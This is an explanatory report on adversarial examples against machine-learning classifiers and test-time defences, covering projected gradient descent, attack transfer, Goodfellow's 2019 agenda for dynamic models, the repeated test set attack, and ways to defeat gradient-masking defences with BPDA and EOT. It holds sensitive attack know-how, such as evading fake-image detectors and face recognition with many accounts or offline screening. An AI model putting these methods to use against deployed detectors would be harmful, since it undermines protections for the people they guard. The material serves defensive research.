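# Defending machine-learning classifiers against adversarial inputs at test time: a research agenda and its open problems

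## What is an adversarial input, and what is a test-time defence?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, or "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. In machine learning, engineers choose a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure sets those numbers from labelled examples. An adversarial input, or adversarial example, is an input that an attacker has designed to make the trained classifier err. A test-time defence is a measure against such inputs that does extra work while the classifier is in use (a period called test time), in addition to any protection from training.

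Most attacks use the loss and its gradient. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the classifier's output is on an input with a known label. It is near zero when the classifier gives the right label with high confidence, and large when it confidently gives a wrong one. The gradient gives, for each adjustable number, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Training uses the gradient to change the classifier's parameters so that the loss falls. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input's pixels, which shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to make the classifier do worse.

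### Adversarial examples

Two groups arrived at this attack separately around 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, came to it from computer security. Their target was a detector of malicious PDF files, which gives each file a score and raises the alarm when the score is above zero. Their attacker starts from a malicious file and looks for the lowest-scoring file within a set distance of it. They noted that a file scoring just below zero would be a poor attack, because the defender could catch it by shifting the threshold slightly. Removing content from a PDF is not feasible, so the attacker can only add it. Even so, *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, reports that adding fewer than ten keywords was enough to evade a linear detector.

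Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a study of image classifiers. For every network and every image they tested, they found a nearly identical image that the network got wrong. In one set of altered photographs, the network classified every image as "ostrich", though the changes were hard to see. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right 51% of the time under random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, but 0% of the time under adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large.

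The simplest kind of classifier helps explain that gap. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, three per pixel. Suppose all the weights have the same size. An attacker who changes every value by the same tiny amount, each in its harmful direction, shifts the total by 3,072 times the effect of a single change. Random changes of that size mostly cancel, and typically shift the total by only about 55 times that effect, 55 being roughly the square root of 3,072. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that linear classifiers have the same weakness.

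Many researchers still use the term "adversarial example" only for small changes. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines it as a slightly altered natural input and illustrates it with a picture of a panda. Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term while co-writing the 2013 paper, has since argued for a wider meaning. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) defines an adversarial example by the attacker's intention, so there need not be a clean original. Goodfellow's example is a phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". Under this definition, an adversarial example can also fail to fool the classifier, so it makes sense to speak of a classifier's error rate on adversarial examples. This report uses the wider meaning.

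### Threat models and the budget

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do, because an attacker who may do anything will always win, for instance by replacing the picture of a cat with a picture of a truck. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says that without a threat model, a claim is often either impossible to refute or trivial to refute. The attacker's goal may be targeted or untargeted. An intruder at a door with face recognition needs a targeted attack, one that makes the system mistake them for someone with access, because being mistaken for a random stranger gains them nothing. In an untargeted attack, any mistake will do.

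In image research, the attacker is nearly always limited to making a small change to a clean test image. This is mostly because the altered image has no label, and paying people to label each one would be slow and expensive. If the change is small enough, evaluators can reuse the original's label. Goodfellow calls this a "toy game" and says it is not a current, applied security problem. It has held researchers' attention because the rules are clear and the defender keeps losing. Carlini and colleagues also take it seriously because a classifier that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks, though one that withstands small changes may still fail against those attacks.

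The standard measure of failure in this game is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right].$$

The expression is easiest to read from the inside out. The classifier $f$ receives an image $x$ plus a change $\delta$, and $L$ is the loss against the true label $y$. The maximum picks the change that gives the highest loss among those of size at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. The subscript $\infty$ means that size is the largest change to any single value in the image. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ averages over test inputs from the data source $\mathcal{D}$. This average treats the inputs as independent, but an attacker need not choose them independently.

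The usual budget is $\epsilon = 8/255$. An image file stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. The attacker can therefore raise or lower each value by at most 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. The attacker can change any number of values, and normally changes nearly all of them.

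If $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the error rate under the best possible attack, and 1 minus that rate is the true robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of images classified correctly without any attack. The maximum in the formula can't be found by trying every variant, because with 17 permitted settings for each of 3,072 values, a small image has about $10^{3780}$ of them. Evaluators instead run a particular attack and count how many images are still classified correctly. A better attack might have fooled the classifier on some of those images, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true one. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) warn in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that this "may give a false sense of security".

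### Projected gradient descent

The workhorse attack is projected gradient descent, which takes the clean image, adds a random change within the budget, and then repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the altered image.
2. Move every value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the budget, by returning any value that has gone too far to the nearest permitted one.

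In symbols, with step size $\alpha$ and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of permitted changes, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the update as

$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta^{t-1}} L(f(x^{t-1}),y)\big)\Big),$$

where $x^{t-1} = x+\delta^{t-1}$. Take the red value of 100 again, with a random start at 103 and a step of 2. If brighter red keeps raising the loss, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, at which point the projection returns it to 108. ("Descent" is a historical accident here: climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.) Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF detectors already had this structure, a gradient step followed by a projection.

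A failed run of projected gradient descent is only weak evidence that an image is safe. The method follows the local gradient, so it can get stuck at a point where no small step helps, even though the classifier makes a mistake elsewhere within the perturbation budget. Some defences also make the gradient unreliable without removing any of the classifier's mistakes.

### What the attacker can see

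Computing the gradient requires full knowledge of the model, which researchers call white-box access. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. Some papers let this attacker see the classifier's confidence, others reveal only the chosen class, and some allow no queries at all. Carlini and colleagues hold that a defence should assume an attacker who knows its inner workings, following the old principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is known.

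Hiding the model also gives limited protection, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input that fools one model also fools another. In tests on handwritten digits by Szegedy and colleagues, examples built against a simple linear classifier caused a 48.1% error rate in a neural network with two hidden layers, while random noise of about the same size caused no errors. Transfer was uneven, however, and examples built against that same network caused an error rate of only 6.6% in a slightly larger network of the same design.

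An attacker can improve the odds that an input built to fool one model will also fool another. Biggio and colleagues had their attacker collect similar data, label it by querying the target, train a surrogate classifier on it and attack the surrogate. An attacker can also build inputs that fool several models at once. Goodfellow reproduces a 2016 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which images built to fool four networks together reduced the accuracy of a fifth, which the attack had not used, to between 0% and 6%.

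### Who moves first

How good a defence looks depends heavily on whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender can collect the attacks and train on them, or design a filter that removes them, and Goodfellow judges that the defender then usually wins. One example is the text CAPTCHA, the distorted letters that websites use to try to keep out bots. Here the website is the attacker, since it is trying to fool the machine, and it has to move first. Machine-learning systems have been reading those letters since 2013.

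If the defender moves first, the attacker can study the published defence and look for whatever it misses. Goodfellow calls this case "extremely difficult" and the main reason why the problem is still unsolved. It is also the realistic case for anyone who releases a product. White-box evaluation assumes this order, because an attacker can have full knowledge of a defence only once it exists. An attack designed with knowledge of the particular defence is called an adaptive attack.

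A test-time defence acts after the attacker's input has arrived, but this does not always remove the attacker's advantage of choosing second. If the attacker knows the procedure and can run a copy of it, the defender has still committed first, and the attacker can choose an input in response.

### Adversarial training, the baseline

Adversarial training is the baseline that every other defence has to beat, and it does nothing at test time. It attacks the training images during training and adjusts the model's parameters to classify the attacked versions correctly. Szegedy and colleagues tried a form of it in 2013, when finding each adversarial example took too much computation for routine use. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues greatly reduced that computation by using a single gradient step, and Madry and colleagues later strengthened the method with projected gradient descent. The current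 recipe for small images uses ten steps of size 2/255 on every training image, so each round of training takes nine times as much computation, by Bartoldson and colleagues' count.

The common benchmark is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, with 10,000 set aside for testing. *RobustBench* introduced a public leaderboard of the same name, which scores classifiers on CIFAR-10 using AutoAttack, an ensemble of white-box and black-box attacks. At the 8/255 budget, an ordinarily trained network scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack. Madry and colleagues' model reaches 44.04% under attack. The top entry in 2026 is still Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 network, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy.

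Some papers report higher figures. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% under AutoAttack for a model that is not on the leaderboard. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports 76.4% after fitting a new final stage to Bartoldson and colleagues' network, but it used its own mix of attacks, under which the unmodified network scored 74.1%. A gain of a point or two is weak evidence of a better defence, because it can disappear under a different attack. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) added an operation to the same network that suppresses small variations in its internal signals. The modified network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack fitted to the new operation, slightly below the original network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks models by AutoAttack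 alone, so it still places the modified network first.

Even with the best trained-in protection, an attacker can make the classifier get roughly one small image in four wrong. The protection also lowers accuracy on clean images. Across the CIFAR-10 models at this budget, Bunzel finds an average loss of 7.59 percentage points against ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The right target for accuracy on attacked images is below 100%. Three members of Bartoldson's team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their network got wrong, and the team used their answers to estimate human accuracy on the full attacked set at about 90%. Humans fell short partly because some of the altered images no longer showed the thing on the label. Three colleagues are a small sample, but the estimate agrees with the ceiling the team extrapolated from its training runs. By the same extrapolation,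 reaching human level with current training methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips.

That leaves a gap of about 16 points that no practical amount of extra training will close, which is a large part of the appeal of test-time defences. The two approaches are hard to compare. RobustBench, as Croce and colleagues explain, excludes randomised models and models that run an optimisation while classifying, because its standard attacks are unreliable against them. Many test-time defences therefore have no official score, and their robustness figures come from whoever chose to attack them.

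Test-time defences come in five main families. Purification alters an input to remove the adversarial change before the classifier processes it. Randomisation introduces fresh randomness at each use, for instance by adding noise to the image, so that the attacker cannot know in advance exactly what computation will be applied to the input. Model change alters the classifier's parameters or internal statistics during deployment, so that an input that fooled it earlier may no longer do so. Abstention lets the classifier reject an input instead of labelling it. Defences based on query history store past inputs and compare each new one with them, because an attacker searching for a mistake tends to send long runs of nearly identical queries.

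## What does the 2019 research agenda for test-time security propose?

*A Research Agenda: Dynamic Models to Defend Against Correlated Attacks* (Goodfellow, 2019) argues that a secure classifier will have to keep changing during deployment. Ian Goodfellow wrote the short article while at Google Brain, and it reports no experiments. The standard measure of robustness averages over randomly chosen images, and the attacker chooses only the small change to each one. Goodfellow considers an attacker who can also choose the image and send it repeatedly, which makes the attack much easier. If the classifier's decision rule stays fixed after training, this attacker needs to find only one mistake and can then repeat it for as long as the classifier is in use.

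### Two assumptions that an attacker can break

Machine learning mostly relies on the assumption that examples are "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means the training and test images all come from the same source. "Independent" means no image depends on any other, just as one roll of a die does not affect the next. When both hold, a classifier that gets 2% of its test images wrong should get about 2% wrong in use.

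An attacker breaks the "identical" part by sending images that the source would hardly ever produce, such as a doctored stop sign. The attacker breaks the "independent" part by choosing each image based on the results of earlier ones, which is called a correlated attack. In the simplest correlated attack, the attacker tries images until one fools the classifier and then sends that image every time.

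Goodfellow's complaint is that most defences deal only with "identical". Goodfellow calls the usual measure "expectimax", because it takes a maximum over the changes but only an average over the images. If the attacker chooses the image too, the average drops out and the measure becomes

$$\max_{(x,y),\;\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

When $L$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, this equals 1 if the classifier gets even one permitted input wrong, so a classifier with 99% robust accuracy scores the same as one with 1%.

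The criticism covers some of Goodfellow's own work. Goodfellow helped set up the game of small changes in 2014 and expected others to solve it quickly. *The case for dynamic defenses against adversarial examples* (Goodfellow, 2019), a workshop talk given in May 2019, counted more than 2,000 papers and no real solution. The workshop's participants shared some of this impatience. Krakovna (2019) reports in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that 14 of the 35 accepted papers were about adversarial examples, and that the panel on research priorities asked for more work with realistic threat models.

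### The test set attack

The agenda's central attack, the "test set attack", comes from *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), a critical review by Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, including Goodfellow. The attacker sends ordinary, unmodified images and hopes that the classifier will get one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to this attack, because each made some errors on clean test images.

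Goodfellow adds the repetition. Let $r$ be the classifier's error rate on clean images and $m$ the number of images that the attacker can send. Finding a mistake takes $1/r$ tries on average, and every later query can repeat it. The error rate under attack is therefore

$$\tilde r=\frac{m-\frac{1}{r}}{m}.$$

If a CIFAR-10 classifier errs on 2% of clean images, an attacker who may send 10,000 images needs about 50 tries to find a mistake. The attacker can then resend that image for the other 9,950 queries, which makes the error rate under attack 99.5%. For any clean error rate $r$ above zero, the error rate under attack $\tilde r$ approaches 1 as the number of queries $m$ grows. The attacker only needs to be able to send images and see the answers, and can do this without gradients or any knowledge of machine learning.

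Adversarial training does not help here, and it can hurt slightly. The ordinary network on RobustBench gets 5.22% of clean images wrong, so an attacker needs about 19 tries to find a mistake. Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarially trained network gets 6.32% wrong, so the search takes about 16. If the attacker can also perturb each image as effectively as the benchmark's attacks do, the search takes about four tries against the trained network and one against the ordinary network, a difference of about three queries. Certificates, which prove that a prediction cannot change under perturbations up to a stated size, also do not help when the classifier already gets the image wrong.

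Attackers can shorten the search without any skill in optimisation. Gilmer and colleagues tested Madry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, then the strongest known defence on that task. They drew a line across each digit at a random angle, which left the digit readable to a person. The median number of queries before the network made a mistake was six.

An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer has to search longer. As a rough rule, Goodfellow divides $r$ by the number of classes, $k$. In the CIFAR-10 example, the attacker would need about 500 tries instead of 50, which is still practical. The search becomes impractical in speech recognition, where every possible sentence counts as a class.

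### When an attacker can search and repeat

Whether any of this matters depends on how cheaply an attacker can look for mistakes. Goodfellow works through two cases.

In one of the agenda's scenarios, a building admits only people on a list. A guard photographs each visitor, and a face-recognition system identifies them from the photograph. Other researchers had already fooled such systems with patterned glasses frames. An attacker who has to test the glasses at the door gets few chances, because the guard may arrest anyone the system rejects, and a person who keeps coming back in different glasses looks suspicious. The usual expectimax measure is informative here because most attackers will not take the risk if the glasses would get only a small share of people through.

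The attackers may instead be able to buy the same system, or build a similar one and rely on attacks transferring from it to the real one. They can then test every member of their group in every design at home, and send the person who reliably gets in. A low error rate still helps a little, because the group must find someone with both the right face and the skills for the job. Goodfellow counts this as a mitigating factor, not a complete defence.

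Gilmer and colleagues had already doubted the glasses scenario. They argued that if there were a guard at the door, an attacker would prefer a good prosthetic disguise that also fooled the guard. They found a ban list scenario more convincing, in which several banned people try to get any one of the group past the cameras, using any disguise that leaves the face mostly visible. This scenario suits the agenda better than Goodfellow's own because the attackers choose who goes in and succeed if the system fails to match that person to the list.

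The other case is a detector of fake images that is right 99% of the time. A propagandist uploads candidate fakes from anonymous accounts and watches which ones the site flags. After about a hundred uploads, one gets through and can then spread widely. Having passed the detector, it is more believable than it would have been if no detector existed. Failed attempts carry no penalty, and since many different images would damage the same politician, the attacker does not care which one passes. Goodfellow restricts the example to the short run. With enough data and computation, game theory predicts that fakes will match real images so closely that detectors do no better than chance, and cryptographic signatures on genuine images may then be more useful.

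The fake-image case depends on new accounts being easy to get. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social media site might ban a user at the first attempt to upload prohibited material. If new accounts are hard to get, the uploader is in much the same position as the visitor at the door.

### Would fewer errors be enough?

Gilmer and colleagues drew a different lesson from the test set attack. Many defences against small changes make a classifier less accurate on ordinary images, so an attacker can beat it more easily by sending ordinary images. They therefore advise researchers to assume that any loss of accuracy on ordinary images makes a system less secure. They would rather see work on reducing errors on ordinary images and on images with random noise, shifts and rotations. Real attackers often have no expertise and use whatever works. For example, ordinary users fooled "Not Hotdog", a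 phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog, with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

Goodfellow disagreed, arguing in a separate subsection of the paper that the volume of errors, meaning how much of the space of possible images the classifier gets wrong, is mostly irrelevant to security. In Goodfellow's view, security depends on whether an attacker can find the errors easily, whether other models share them and whether they are repeatable. For example, an attack that takes a single gradient step produces one altered image per original. These isolated points have no volume, yet most undefended models get nearly all of them wrong.

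The 2019 agenda backs this position with arithmetic. By the formula above, a defender who wants to hold the error rate under attack to 5% over 10,000 queries needs an $r$ of roughly $10^{-4}$, or one mistake in 10,000 images. The formula is a poor approximation at that point, however. It uses the average length of the search, when the search may in fact end early or never succeed. The following correction is this report's own calculation. Query number $j$ is an error if the attacker has found a mistake by then, which has probability $1-(1-r)^j$. Adding this up over all the queries gives the expected number of errors:

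$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(1-(1-r)^j\Big)=m-\frac{(1-r)\big(1-(1-r)^m\big)}{r}.$$

At $r=0.02$ this comes to 9,951 errors in 10,000, which matches the 99.51% that Goodfellow gives for the example. At $r=10^{-4}$ the short formula gives no errors, while the exact one gives about 3,680, an error rate of 37%. The two differ because about 63% of searches succeed within the 10,000 queries, many of them early. To hold the error rate under attack to 5%, $r$ must be about $10^{-5}$. The attacker then has roughly a one in ten chance of finding a mistake and, when successful, finds it on average about halfway through the queries.

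The correction strengthens Goodfellow's case by a factor of ten. An error rate of one in 100,000 images is about 6,000 times lower than the error rate of Bartoldson and colleagues' network on clean images, and CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images are too few to measure a rate that low.

It may also be impossible, because some images are ambiguous. The Bayes error rate of a task is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach given that ambiguity. Goodfellow knew of no good way to estimate it for CIFAR-10, but thought it well above $10^{-4}$ for many tasks. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) and *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) later estimated it from disagreement among human labellers. Both use a version of the CIFAR-10 test set in which about 50 people labelled each image, which gives about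 half a million labels. The simplest estimate averages the share of dissenting labels, so five careless labels would produce an apparent Bayes error of $10^{-5}$. Labels of this kind can therefore hardly settle whether a classifier could get that low.

An ambiguous image may also be of little use to an attacker, since people would not agree that the classifier had got it wrong. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that removes the ambiguity by using only images that every human judge calls a bird or every judge calls a bicycle. Defenders publish their code, attackers may submit any image, and a defence fails if it gives one confident wrong answer. The classifier may abstain on any attack image but on no more than 20% of a set of clean ones. A defence wins if it goes unbroken for 90 days. Goodfellow, one of the contest's proposers, expects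 the winner to need a defence against correlated attacks.

In November 2025, the contest's code page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, still described the full contest as in preparation. The page lists a December 2019 entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato that scored 100% against every fixed attack in the warm-up. Even for two easily distinguished classes, then, nobody has shown a classifier that makes no confident mistakes against attackers who are free to search for them.

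The review by Gilmer and colleagues reports that, on one artificial dataset, an attacker could reliably find errors in networks whose test error was below $10^{-8}$. Finding an error by sending ordinary images at random would take more than 100 million tries on average, but an attacker can find one by optimising. This favours Goodfellow's view that a low error rate is not a defence. Results on the same dataset also support the other side, because the networks were already nearly as robust as their test error allowed, so only a large further cut in errors could have made them more robust.

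Fewer errors help when an attacker has few tries. With $r=10^{-4}$, a hundred queries give a 1% chance of finding a mistake. That may be enough protection against the visitor at the door, but it only delays the anonymous uploader. In the 2019 talk, Goodfellow described Gilmer and colleagues as using the test set attack "to argue against studying ML security". This is unfair, because they criticise work on unrealistically restricted attackers and ask for more work on real ones.

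Goodfellow also gives weight to clean accuracy, advising designers in the 2018 lecture to choose between models by estimating how often each will face an attack. Adversarial logit pairing, a defence for the large ImageNet benchmark, would be the better choice only if at least 7.1% of inputs were adversarial. A stronger attack on the defence would raise that threshold. The calculation also uses the same share of attacks for every model, although Goodfellow concedes that attackers may prefer the weaker ones.

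### Why randomness and abstention do not rescue a fixed model

By 2019, Goodfellow no longer thought it sufficient to randomize a classifier's answers so that it does not repeat its mistakes. He had recommended this in the 2018 lecture, saying that of two models with the same volume of errors, he preferred the one that does not keep making the same mistake on the same input.

A random classifier gives each class a probability and draws its answer from those probabilities. Suppose it labels a picture of a cat "dog" with probability 0.5, "cat" with probability 0.4 and "fox" with probability 0.1. An attacker who keeps sending that picture gets a wrong answer 60% of the time. Whenever a wrong class is at least as likely as the true one, the true class has a probability of at most 0.5, so the classifier errs at least half the time. The error rate is lowest, at exactly half, when the true class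 and one other each have probability 0.5.

Randomness makes the attacker work harder because a wrong answer may be a fluke. The attacker has to send promising inputs several times, estimate an error rate for each, and decide when to stop looking for a better one. Over a long deployment, this extra work becomes negligible. A defence can avoid the 50% floor only if there is no input on which a wrong class is the most likely answer. Even then, the attacker can look for the input with the highest error rate and repeat it. In the talk, Goodfellow rated randomness the best defence considered up to that point, "but far from enough".

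A classifier whose answers to the same input vary is still static if the probability of each answer stays the same throughout deployment. A dynamic model changes those probabilities over time.

Abstention has the same problem if the rule for abstaining never changes. Refusing doubtful inputs turns many mistakes into refusals, which lowers $r$. If a rule catches 99 of every 100 mistakes, $r$ falls from 0.02 to 0.0002, and the average search grows from 50 tries to 5,000. By the exact formula, an attacker still achieves an error rate of about 57% with 10,000 queries and 99.5% with a million. A classifier can bring $r$ to zero by refusing every input, but Goodfellow finds it hard to imagine a fixed rule that does so while refusing only a few.

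### Memorising past inputs

Goodfellow offers a deliberately crude example to show that a changing model can do better. The classifier stores every input it receives, answers as usual when an input is new, and abstains when an input repeats. Goodfellow calls this a "hello world" defence and the test set attack a "hello world" attack, after the trivial program that beginners write first.

Against that attack, the memorising classifier outperforms every fixed one that ever makes a mistake. An attacker who keeps sending new images causes errors at the ordinary rate $r$, which is 2% in the running example, and an attacker who repeats a known mistake gets only refusals. The same attack drives a fixed deterministic classifier to a 99.5% error rate. However, the attacker can push the memorising classifier's refusal rate towards 100%, which some applications can tolerate. A spam filter, for example,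 can treat every message on which it abstains as spam.

The advantage depends heavily on the classifier being allowed to abstain. If it must always answer, Goodfellow has it pick a class at random for repeated inputs. With ten classes, it is then wrong on 90% of repeats. If the attacker will accept any mistake, this is worse than the best fixed random model, which is wrong 50% of the time. An attacker who wants one particular class gets it only 10% of the time, but the best possible fixed random model does equally well against that attacker.

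The defence can also harm honest users. If two people receive the same legitimate email and both their mail programs query the filter, the filter refuses the later query. Standard benchmarks contain hardly any exact repeats, so a researcher who tested the defence on them would see no loss of clean accuracy and could miss this problem. The rule also makes a new attack possible. Someone could submit a copy of a rival's newsletter to the filter in advance, which would send every later copy to the spam folder.

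The defence is also easy to evade, because changing one pixel of a previously misclassified input by one step makes it count as new. The defender can respond by refusing near matches too, and the attacker can then make larger changes. Goodfellow leaves this arms race to others, and researchers have since taken it up in work on stored queries.

A white-box attacker does not even need to vary the inputs. The attacker can screen images offline on a private copy of the model and keep those the model misclassifies. With $r=0.02$, screening half a million images yields about 10,000 different mistakes. Sending each one once gives an error rate of 100% over 10,000 queries, and memorising does not help against this attacker because no input is repeated.

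### The open problems

Goodfellow claims only to have shown that some dynamic defence can beat every fixed one against one simple attack. In the talk, Goodfellow stresses that dynamic models are "necessary", not "sufficient". Even the claim of necessity depends on assuming that an attacker gets enough queries to find a mistake and gains something by repeating it. Most of what a practical dynamic defence would need has yet to be worked out.

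One difficulty with a dynamic defence is updating the model safely while people are using it. Engineers normally train a model, freeze its parameters, test it thoroughly and only then release it, because training updates are unreliable and can ruin a model. The test results continue to apply while the parameters stay frozen. A dynamic defence changes the model after release, so earlier tests no longer provide the same assurance, and nobody can yet verify in advance that a training procedure will keep producing good updates indefinitely.

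The updates must also be hard to predict. Goodfellow hopes for a "white fading to black box" situation, in which the attacker has a full description of the model at one moment but quickly loses track as it changes. Memorisation doesn't meet this requirement because the attacker can foresee all of its changes. Later researchers have tried several ways of changing models in use. Even a successful method might leave as many mistakes as before and only make them hard to find. In the talk, Goodfellow was somewhat uneasy that security might turn out to be more about hiding flaws than removing them.

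A model that changes at test time can change only so much, because it must still classify honest inputs correctly. Its decision boundary, where its answer switches from one class to another, has to stay near the true boundary between the classes. Goodfellow suggests that the model abstain on inputs close to the boundary. Honest users also send such inputs, and the agenda does not estimate how many of these the model would refuse to classify.

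A system that memorises inputs can detect when someone repeats one, but memorising cannot supply the right answer. Goodfellow proposes active learning, in which the system asks a person to label suspicious inputs and then learns from the labels. Some social media sites already collect similar labels by letting users flag prohibited content, as Gilmer and colleagues mention, though these reports may arrive late. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, still treats the move from static to adaptive defences as an open problem. It lists as obstacles delayed feedback about which attacks succeeded, high rates of false alarms when the attacks change, and the risk that the defences themselves open new vulnerabilities. It recommends testing such defences on a continuing stream of inputs and including cumulative harm among the measures, because a fixed test set cannot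 show how a defence and an attacker respond to each other.

Limiting access is the most conventional of Goodfellow's proposals. Most honest users need few queries, while an attacker needs about $1/r$, where $r$ is the model's error rate, so a cap on each user gives the model time to change before anyone finds a mistake. If the cap is ten queries and $r=0.02$, each account has an 18% chance of finding a mistake, and a handful of accounts will probably be enough. At $r=10^{-4}$ the chance is 0.1%, and an attacker would need hundreds of accounts. Reducing errors, as Gilmer and colleagues recommend, therefore helps much more when queries are capped.

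Goodfellow expects many defences to depend on each other in this way. The agenda compares security under attack to a logical "AND", where performance is close to zero if any necessary part is missing. Adding one good part to an incomplete system may therefore bring no measurable benefit. If that is right, researchers who test components one at a time could discard essential ones. The same claim also makes the agenda hard to refute, because a supporter can always blame a dynamic defence's failure on some other missing part.

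The 2018 lecture gives broader advice on where to look for those parts. The best results on small changes had come from training directly on the measure that researchers would later report, but the gains did not carry over to other kinds of attack. Goodfellow therefore recommends indirect methods such as label smoothing, which trains a model to be slightly less than fully confident in the right label. These methods might generalise better because they do not target any one attack. The lecture also calls for threat models beyond small changes, for work on messy real problems as well as clean toy ones, and for work outside computer vision. It treats security as a separate goal from accuracy. Besides mistakes that do not repeat, Goodfellow wants mistakes that come with low confidence, are hard to find, are of little value to an attacker and do not transfer from related models. He also wants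 models that attackers cannot easily reconstruct by probing them.

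## Why have so many claimed defences failed when re-tested?

Many of the more than 2,000 papers that Goodfellow counted in 2019 reported a defence that seemed to work, but often the researchers had tested it with an attack that was unlikely to break it. A defence can raise measured robust accuracy without removing any of the classifier's mistakes, by making them harder for the attack used in the test to find. When it does so by making the gradient useless, researchers call this obfuscated gradients, or gradient masking. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the field's history as a "persistent cycle" of new defences that adaptive attacks then break.

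### How a defence makes the gradient useless

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) identified three kinds of obfuscated gradient: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding.

Rounding an image's colour values shatters the gradient that gradient-based attacks rely on. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest ten before classifying the image, and the attacker may change each value by up to 8. Red values of 99, 100 and 101 all round to 100, so a tiny change to a value of 100 has no effect on the loss. The gradient is therefore zero, and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. The attacker could still raise the value to 106, which rounds to 110, so the rounding enlarges the change from 6 to 10.

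Limited numerical precision can also make the gradient vanish by accident. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right class. If that probability is 0.9999999999, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, and the computed gradient is zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes this failure in networks trained on voting datasets. The networks often gave one of two classes a probability of exactly 1, and a modified loss solved the problem.

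Stochastic gradients come from defences that draw random numbers at test time. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the loss by 3 units in half of the random draws and lowers it by 1 unit in the other half. Brightening the pixel helps the attacker because it raises the loss by 1 unit on average. But projected gradient descent uses only the sign of the gradient, so an attacker who uses one draw per step moves the pixel up about as often as down and makes no progress.

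Vanishing gradients come from long computations, such as a defence that cleans an image in 100 successive steps. To find the gradient, the software multiplies the effects of all the steps. If each step shrinks a small change to 0.3 of its size, the product is about $5\times10^{-53}$, which is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores zero. If each step triples the change, the product is too large to store.

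### Two standard remedies

The remedy for a shattered gradient is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Software finds a gradient in two passes. It runs the network forwards to get an output, then works backwards through the same steps to find how each one affected the loss. BPDA leaves the forward pass alone and replaces the troublesome step with a smooth stand-in on the backward pass. If a defence applies a preprocessing step $g$ before the classifier $f$, and $g$ changes the image only slightly, the simplest stand-in treats $g$ as if it did nothing:

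$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

In the rounding example, the attacker uses the classifier's gradient at the rounded value of 100 to decide which way to move the unrounded value. With steps of 2, the red value goes to 102, 104 and then 106, where the rounded value jumps to 110. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack usually needs more steps. The forward pass must still use the real defence. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on both passes, their attack became much weaker against one defence and failed completely against another.

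The remedy for randomness is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several random draws before each step. If $t$ is the defence's random change to the image, then

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

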